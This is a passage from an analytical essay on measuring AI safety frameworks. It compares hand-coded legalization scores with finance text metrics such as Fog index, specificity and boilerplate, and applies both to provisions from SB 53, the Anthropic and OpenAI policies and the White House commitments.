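GovAI names SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act as regulation that builds on voluntary frameworks. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. It defines such a developer as one that uses more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and has more than $500 million in annual revenue, so outsiders can usually tell who is covered. California's Attorney General can sue a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", and a court can impose a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

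The Act also lists topics that a framework must cover, such as the developer's thresholds, its mitigations and its use of third parties to assess risk. It does not set the thresholds or the required strength of the mitigations. Compliance therefore means doing what the developer wrote. If OpenAI's promise about safeguards appeared in its SB 53 framework, the codes would change as follows.

| Code | In a voluntary policy | In an SB 53 framework |
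|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Low | High |
| Wording | Exit | Exit |
| Trigger | Moderate | Moderate |
| Response | Low | Low |
| Delegation | Low | High |

The promise's scores for legal force and delegation rise from the bottom of the scale to the top, although the promise itself does not change. It is still only as precise as the developer made it, and its exit clause still applies. A developer that lowered its safeguards because a rival had released a dangerous system would comply with its framework if it followed the framework's conditions for doing so.

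A single total would hide this. Suppose low counts as 0, moderate as 1 and high as 2, and a coder adds the scores for legal force, trigger, response and delegation, for a maximum of 8. OpenAI's promise scores 1 as a voluntary policy and 5 inside an SB 53 framework, while Anthropic's waiting period scores 3. OpenAI's vague promise therefore ranks below Anthropic's exact one before the law applies and above it afterwards, although a court would still have to work out what "sufficiently minimise" means. Reporting each dimension separately shows where the improvement came from.

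Courts might eventually make such phrases more exact, as they did with the Sherman Act. But the Sherman Act applied to every competitor, while each developer writes its own framework. A ruling on one company's "sufficiently minimise" would only partly help to interpret another's "adequate", and the first company could rewrite its phrase after the ruling. Courts will therefore probably clarify these phrases more slowly. There will probably also be fewer rulings, because only the Attorney General can sue.

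The duty may also affect how companies word their promises. Suppose the Attorney General could prove 80% of breaches of an exact promise and 10% of breaches of a vague one. With a penalty of $1 million, the expected cost of a breach would be $800,000 for the exact promise and $100,000 for the vague one, so lawyers might advise vaguer wording. However, the penalty is small for companies of this size, so concern for their reputation may matter more, and that could favour either wording.

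The coder has to find out which document a legal duty covers before raising any code. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit SB 53 and the EU Code, and described its Preparedness Framework as also covering internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements. Anthropic likewise addresses SB 53's specific thresholds in "separate compliance frameworks", though it adds that its Responsible Scaling Policy may serve some regulatory requirements. The table therefore keeps the code for legal force low for both companies' main policies. A commitment that appears in both a company's main policy and its compliance framework would get the higher code, so a complete study would need to compare the two documents line by line.

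Separate documents may be easier to manage because California, the EU and the companies use different definitions. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes thresholds of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage from a single incident, while Anthropic's own policy uses the term in its "plain meaning". But separation also lets a company keep its more ambitious promises in the document that nobody can enforce, and the texts do not show which reason mattered more.

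SB 53 also has some effect on the voluntary documents, because it prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. A company could therefore break the law by claiming in a voluntary policy to have safeguards it did not have, but not by truthfully reporting that it had dropped one. A coder can record this legal duty of honesty about the policy in its own column and leave the code for the promise itself low.

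A legislature can also make a promise binding by writing its content into a statute. Amodei proposes laws that include speed limits on AI systems improving their successors. If a law set a waiting period of 14 or 60 days, its legal force would be high, the response would be as precise as it is now, and the company could not change the number. A duty to follow its framework would also make Anthropic's 14 days enforceable if the framework included them, but the company could replace them with "a short period" and publish its reasons within 30 days.

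## Comparing legalization codes with finance metrics on AI safety frameworks

If Anthropic replaced "14 days" in its waiting period with "a short period", a coder would give the promise a lower precision code. Software could also detect the change. Accounting and finance researchers have used such software for years on companies' reports to investors, mostly to learn whether the reports are informative rather than how far a company has bound itself. But their metrics take almost no effort to run on any document, so they are an obvious alternative to coding safety commitments by hand.

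### Six metrics for company filings

Much of this research uses the 10-K, the annual report that American public companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. In *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure*, Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2017) measured 75,991 of these reports from 10,452 companies for the years 1996 to 2013. The first five metrics in the table come from that paper. The sixth comes from other finance research, which usually takes its list of weak words from a dictionary by Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald.

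| Metric | Definition | Median 10-K |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Number of words | 37,370 |
| Fog index | 0.4 × (average words per sentence + percentage of words with more than two syllables) | 21.2 |
| Specificity | Names of people, places and organisations, plus dates, times, percentages and sums of money, per 1,000 words | 51 |
| Boilerplate | Share of words in sentences with a four-word phrase that at least 75% of companies used that year | 29% |
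| Year-to-year similarity | Share of words in sentences with an eight-word phrase from the company's previous report | 67% |
| Weak modal words | Number of words such as "may", "might", "could" and "possibly" | – |

The Fog index is supposed to equal the years of schooling a reader needs to understand a text. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Ever-Expanding 10-K*, the median 10-K required 21.6 years in 2013, roughly the schooling of someone with a doctorate. The index is more useful for comparing documents than as a literal estimate of schooling.

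Dyer and colleagues found that the median report grew from about 23,000 words to almost 50,000 over the period, while its text became more repetitive and less specific. Fair value, internal controls and risk factors, three of their 150 topics, account for virtually all of the growth. Each grew sharply when a new disclosure requirement took effect, and companies to which a requirement was probably less relevant often responded with especially generic text. The same could happen to safety frameworks, because SB 53 lists topics that every large developer's framework must cover. A developer with little to say about one of them could copy a competitor's paragraph, and a boilerplate metric would detect the copying much faster than a panel of coders.

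Finance researchers have also linked their metrics to events outside the text. *Textual Analysis and International Financial Reporting* (Lang and Stice-Lawrence, 2014) covers more than 15,000 companies from 42 countries outside the United States. It found that features of a company's annual report were correlated with how easily its shares traded, how much of it institutions owned and how many analysts followed it. When countries made international accounting standards mandatory, reports became longer and contained less boilerplate. According to BloombergQuint, economists at Harvard Business School and the University of Illinois at Chicago found that changes in the wording of a company's 10-K had little immediate effect on its stock but strongly predicted the stock's later movements. The finance metrics have an advantage here because nobody has yet tested hand codes for AI safety commitments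 against outcomes in this way.

### Four AI provisions scored both ways

The next table restates four of the coded provisions in plain sentences and replaces each developer's name with "the company", so that readers can check every count by hand. The scores therefore show how the metrics work on these restated provisions and do not rank the original documents.

| Provision | Restated wording |
|---|---|
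| Seoul, paragraph IV | A company will not develop or deploy a model at all if mitigations cannot keep its risks below the company's thresholds. |
| Anthropic 3.4 (delay) | If clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon match it, the company will delay a highly capable model until a strong argument shows that catastrophic risk is contained. |
| Anthropic, waiting period | The company will not use a new frontier model for research on more capable models for 14 days after training it. |
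| OpenAI | The company will not deploy a model with High capability until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. It may adjust its requirements if a rival releases such a model without comparable safeguards. |

The waiting-period sentence has 21 words, of which two ("company" and "capable"), or 9.5%, have more than two syllables. Its Fog index is therefore 0.4 × (21 + 9.5) = 12.2. It contains one specific item, "14 days", or 48 per 1,000 words. The imprecise-sentence share uses the seven core vague words and the synonyms "sufficient" and "sufficiently".

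| Measure | Seoul | Anthropic 3.4 | Waiting period | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imprecise-sentence share | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Fog index | 16.0 | 19.9 | 12.2 | 15.0 |
| Specificity per 1,000 words | 0 | 0 | 48 | 0 |
| Weak modal words | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Hand code: trigger | Low | Low | Moderate | Moderate |
| Hand code: response | High | Low | High | Low |

The legalization codes and finance metrics agree about the waiting period, which has the best pair of hand codes, the lowest Fog index and the only specific item. If "a short period" replaced "14 days", specificity would fall from 48 to zero and the Fog index would rise to 14.3, in line with the lower hand code. But the imprecise-sentence share would stay at zero, because "short" is not among the words counted. The sentence would also count as unchanged under the similarity metric, because it would keep the eight words "use a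 new frontier model for research on".

The weak modal count can also help find exit clauses. The only "may" in OpenAI's provision is in its exit clause. Counting over the whole document would help with Google DeepMind's framework too, because the earlier version put its exit in the introduction. A sentence saying that adoption "may depend" on other organisations contains two words from the finance dictionary, so a quick search would find it.

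The metrics perform worst on Anthropic's delay commitment. It has the lowest hand codes of the four, but it contains no listed vague words and no weak modal words. All the room for judgement is in the phrases "clear evidence", "highly capable" and "strong argument". Its Fog index is high, but mostly because the sentence is long. Moving the condition about competitors into a second sentence beginning "This applies only if" lowers the index from 19.9 to 13.9 without changing what the company has promised.

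### Specific words without a commitment

Specificity is the most promising finance metric for precision, but it counts details even in sentences that contain no commitment. Suppose a developer writes, "In 2025 the company ran 412 safety tests over 9 months in London and spent $30 million on them." The date, period, place and sum of money are 4 specific items in 19 words, or 211 per 1,000, which is more than four times the waiting period's score.

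*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) analysed the commitments that the White House obtained from AI companies in 2023. The version that seven companies accepted in July covered models more powerful than the current industry frontier, and gave GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and DALL-E 2 as examples. If product names count as specific items, this wording has 5 in 40 words, or 125 per 1,000, about two and a half times the rate in the median annual report. The version that eight more companies signed in September covered models more powerful than the signing company's own most advanced model. This wording contains no names or numbers, so its specificity is zero.

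The September wording demands more of a company that trails the frontier, because it would cover the company's next improvement. Under the July wording, the company could release several better models without the commitments covering any of them. The July wording is also unclear about whether "currently released" refers to the day of signing or the day a new model comes out, and the five product names it lists do not resolve this.

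The seventh commitment in the same set gives the opposite result. The companies "commit generally" to empowering trust and safety teams, advancing safety research and privacy, protecting children and managing risks. The 33-word sentence has no core vague words or weak modal words, so it scores perfectly on both counts. But its specificity score is zero, and its Fog index is about 25, worse than the median 10-K's. Wang and colleagues call the commitment exceptionally broad and ask what would count as satisfactory protection of children. Here the finance metrics are closer to a human reader's judgement than the list of vague words that scholars derived from treaties.

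### Six criteria for comparing the two families

| Criterion | Hand codes for obligation, precision and delegation | Finance metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Capture binding force | Yes | No |
| Separate rules from standards | Yes, if coders score trigger and response separately | Only when a number, date or name marks the rule |
| Work on a dozen documents | Yes | Partly |
| Cheap to repeat | No | Yes |
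| Resist gaming | Moderately | Poorly |
| Track revisions | Slowly, but coders can see the direction | Quickly, but without the direction |

The finance metrics don't measure binding force at all. If OpenAI moved its promise word for word from its voluntary policy into its SB 53 framework, every finance metric would stay the same, although the promise's legal force would rise from low to high. The Fog index doesn't even distinguish "will" from "should". A researcher could add a variable for legal status, but would have to look up the law to fill it in, which is the main work of coding legal force by hand.

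As a way to tell rules from standards, the specificity metric has the same weakness as searching treaties for numerical targets, because many clear rules contain no numbers. For example, the response in the Seoul commitments has a high legalization code but a specificity of zero. Numbers can also make a threshold look more exact than it is, as with Anthropic's threshold for automated research.

The small number of frameworks is a more technical difficulty. The boilerplate metric needs a phrase to appear in 75% of documents, which is 9 out of 12. If nine frameworks contain the phrase "biological, radiological and nuclear", every sentence with that phrase counts as boilerplate. If one of the nine companies then switches to "CBRN", none of those sentences counts. Dyer and colleagues also drop every word that appears in fewer than 100 documents before they look for topics, which would delete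 the entire text of twelve frameworks. Word counts and the Fog index still work, but a quirk of drafting that would average out over 75,991 reports can change the ranking of twelve frameworks.

The finance metrics are also clearly faster to apply. If two coders each gave five codes to 40 provisions in each of 12 frameworks, they would assign 4,800 codes. At one minute per code, that would take 80 hours of work, before resolving any disagreements. The coders would have to repeat much of this work whenever a company revised its policy, whereas a program could score every version in a few seconds and give the same result each time.

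Word counts are comparable only if everyone prepares the text in the same way. The median report in Dyer and colleagues' sample had about 23,000 words in 1996, whereas BloombergQuint gives about 15,000 for the typical company in 1995. One year of growth can't explain that gap, so it must come from the sample or from decisions about which parts of a filing count as text. Anyone who publishes scores for safety frameworks should also publish the rules they used to clean the text.

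Companies can easily manipulate the metrics once they know they are in use. A developer could split its long sentences and write "reserves the right to" instead of "may". Replacing "the company" with "Anthropic" in the waiting-period sentence would raise specificity from 48 to 100 per 1,000 words. Hand codes are harder to manipulate because a coder asks who decides whether the company has complied, and a synonym does not change the answer. But a developer can still earn a high precision code with an exact promise that is trivial to keep.

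The finance metrics are most useful for analyzing revisions. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification. They argue that outsiders cannot easily distinguish sensible adaptation from retreat without a change log. A similarity score would quickly show that Anthropic's version 3.0 was a rewrite and that most later changes were small.

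But small changes can matter a great deal. When the UN climate secretariat changed "shall" to "should" in Article 4(4) of the Paris Agreement, more than eight words in a row after it stayed the same, so the metric would have counted the whole sentence as copied. A plain comparison that lists every altered word is just as easy to run and would show the change. A coder can then read only the altered sentences and judge whether each change made the promise firmer or weaker.

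### Scoring what companies did

Wang and colleagues set out to assess companies' conduct, which neither legalization codes nor finance metrics measure. Their rubric turns the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the wording of a commitment. For each of the 16 companies that had signed by July 2024, they looked for evidence the company itself had made public by the end of that year. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had signed a year after the first group, scored lowest, at 13%.

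The researchers had to write exact tests to score the vague commitments. A company passed the indicator on trust and safety teams if it identified such a team and showed that the team had adequate resources or authority. Only Google and Inflection passed. The test is reasonable, but the companies never agreed to it, and another research group could have written an easier one. When no court interprets a standard, whoever writes the rubric decides what it requires.

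Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator and agreed on 363 (75.6%). The article calls this substantial agreement, which looks generous after correcting for chance. If each scorer awarded a point about 53% of the time, as in the final scores, they would agree on about half of the pairs by chance. Kappa would then be about 0.51, well below the usual minimum of 0.67. The article names ambiguous wording as a core source of the disagreements, so the low kappa partly reflects the commitments' imprecision. Publishing the agreement rate for each commitment would show which ones caused the disagreements.

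The commitment on watermarking and tracing the origin of content has the highest average score, 92%, because companies that make no audio or image models passed automatically. The eight companies that do make them average 84%. For the commitment on protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the abstract gives an average of 17% and the results section gives 22.9%. The company scores support the lower figure. Eleven companies scored zero, three met two of the three indicators, and the remaining two must have met one each, for a total of 8 points out of 48, or 17%.

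The total also gives more weight to commitments that the rubric splits into more indicators. Public reporting has seven of the 30 indicators and rewards for outside reports of vulnerabilities have two, so public reporting counts three and a half times as much. A company that improves its documentation can therefore gain more points than one that starts paying people to report flaws.

### Grading whole frameworks

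Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, propose seven criteria in three groups, with a grade from A to F for each:

- Effectiveness: credibility and robustness
- Adherence: feasibility, compliance and empowerment (whether the people who carry out the framework have the resources and independence they need)
- Assurance: transparency and external scrutiny

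The rubric overlaps with legalization in that its transparency criterion includes precise language and its external scrutiny criterion resembles a weak form of delegation, but it has no criterion for legal force. Most of its other criteria cover questions that the legalization scheme deliberately leaves out, above all whether the framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it. Anthropic's 14-day wait could count as a clear response and still get a poor grade for credibility if 14 days is too short to matter. It would probably get a good grade for feasibility because it is so short.

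Alaga and colleagues suggest that experts could grade frameworks through a survey, a Delphi study (where they discuss their first grades and then revise them) or an audit with access to confidential information. They have published only sample grades for hypothetical frameworks. They also warn that graders may struggle to tell neighbouring grades apart, and advise against a single overall grade.

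For anyone who still wants a single overall score, they mention multiplying the weighted scores of the three groups. This usefully penalizes a framework that is very bad in one group. Scores of 5, 5 and 1 have a higher sum than scores of 3, 3 and 3, but a lower product (25 against 27). However, the weights in that formula don't affect the ranking. Doubling the weight on effectiveness, for example, doubles both products, to 50 and 54. Weights would affect the ranking only if they were used as exponents.

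Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the risk management organisation SaferAI, scored 12 companies' safety frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of any of the 12 on every criterion would score 54%. That figure is encouraging, but it depends on the number of companies compared, since adding another could raise it but not lower it.

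Their criteria come closer to the legalization codes than the rubric's do. The researchers found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for significant decisions, including whether to pause development. A weak modal count would catch the first phrase and the vague-word list the second, so simple counts can find some of what the researchers documented with 780 scores. The counts would not detect missing content, however, such as an executive risk officer, a criterion on which the median company scored zero. The scores date from December 2025, before Anthropic rewrote its policy, and they measure whether commitments were present, not how good they were.

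*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) rates six whole systems of governance, from algorithms used in criminal sentencing to the voluntary commitments of AI developers, as strong, adequate, strained or failing on six dimensions from political theory. One dimension, accountability, requires that outsiders can see what an actor does, demand reasons and impose consequences. Another, non-domination, requires that the people affected can effectively challenge decisions. Rost rates the voluntary commitments as failing on legitimacy, accountability, non-domination and institutional resilience, and as strained on the other two. He is the only rater and presents the results as hypotheses for others to test.

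Accountability in this sense is close to delegation, and the failing grade fits the low codes for the Seoul commitments and OpenAI's promise. But Rost treats the White House commitments, the Seoul commitments and the companies' own policies as one case, so the grade can't reflect differences between them. It also obscures two recent changes. Rost treats SB 53 as a law about reporting and does not count its duty to comply with a published framework, although that duty lets a court impose consequences. Anthropic has also accepted outside review of some of its risk reports. Coding each provision separately would record both changes, whereas someone grading the whole system has to decide whether they justify changing the single grade.

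### Which tool suits which question

The legalization codes are better than the finance metrics for studying how far AI developers have committed themselves, mainly because legal force and outside authority depend on facts that are not in the wording. The finance metrics are better used as a first pass to help coders decide where to look.

| Question | Suitable tool |
|---|---|
| Has a framework changed, and where? | A word-by-word comparison of versions, with a similarity score for long histories |
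| Are companies copying one another's text? | Boilerplate metric, with a reader to check common technical terms |
| How far does a promise bind the company, and who can judge a breach? | Hand codes for legal force, wording and delegation |
| Could an outsider tell whether the company had complied? | Hand codes for trigger and response |
| Has the company done what it promised? | Indicators of conduct, as in Wang and colleagues |
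| Which good practices does a framework lack? | Detailed criteria, as in Stelling and colleagues |
| Would the framework keep risks acceptable if the company followed it? | Expert grading, as in Alaga and colleagues |
| Is self-governance by developers an acceptable arrangement at all? | Ratings of whole systems, as in Rost |

A small team could combine several of these methods with modest effort. It could code the main commitments in each framework once, compare each new version with the previous one, and recode only the provisions whose words, definitions or exit clauses have changed. It would also have to watch for new laws that change a commitment's legal force.
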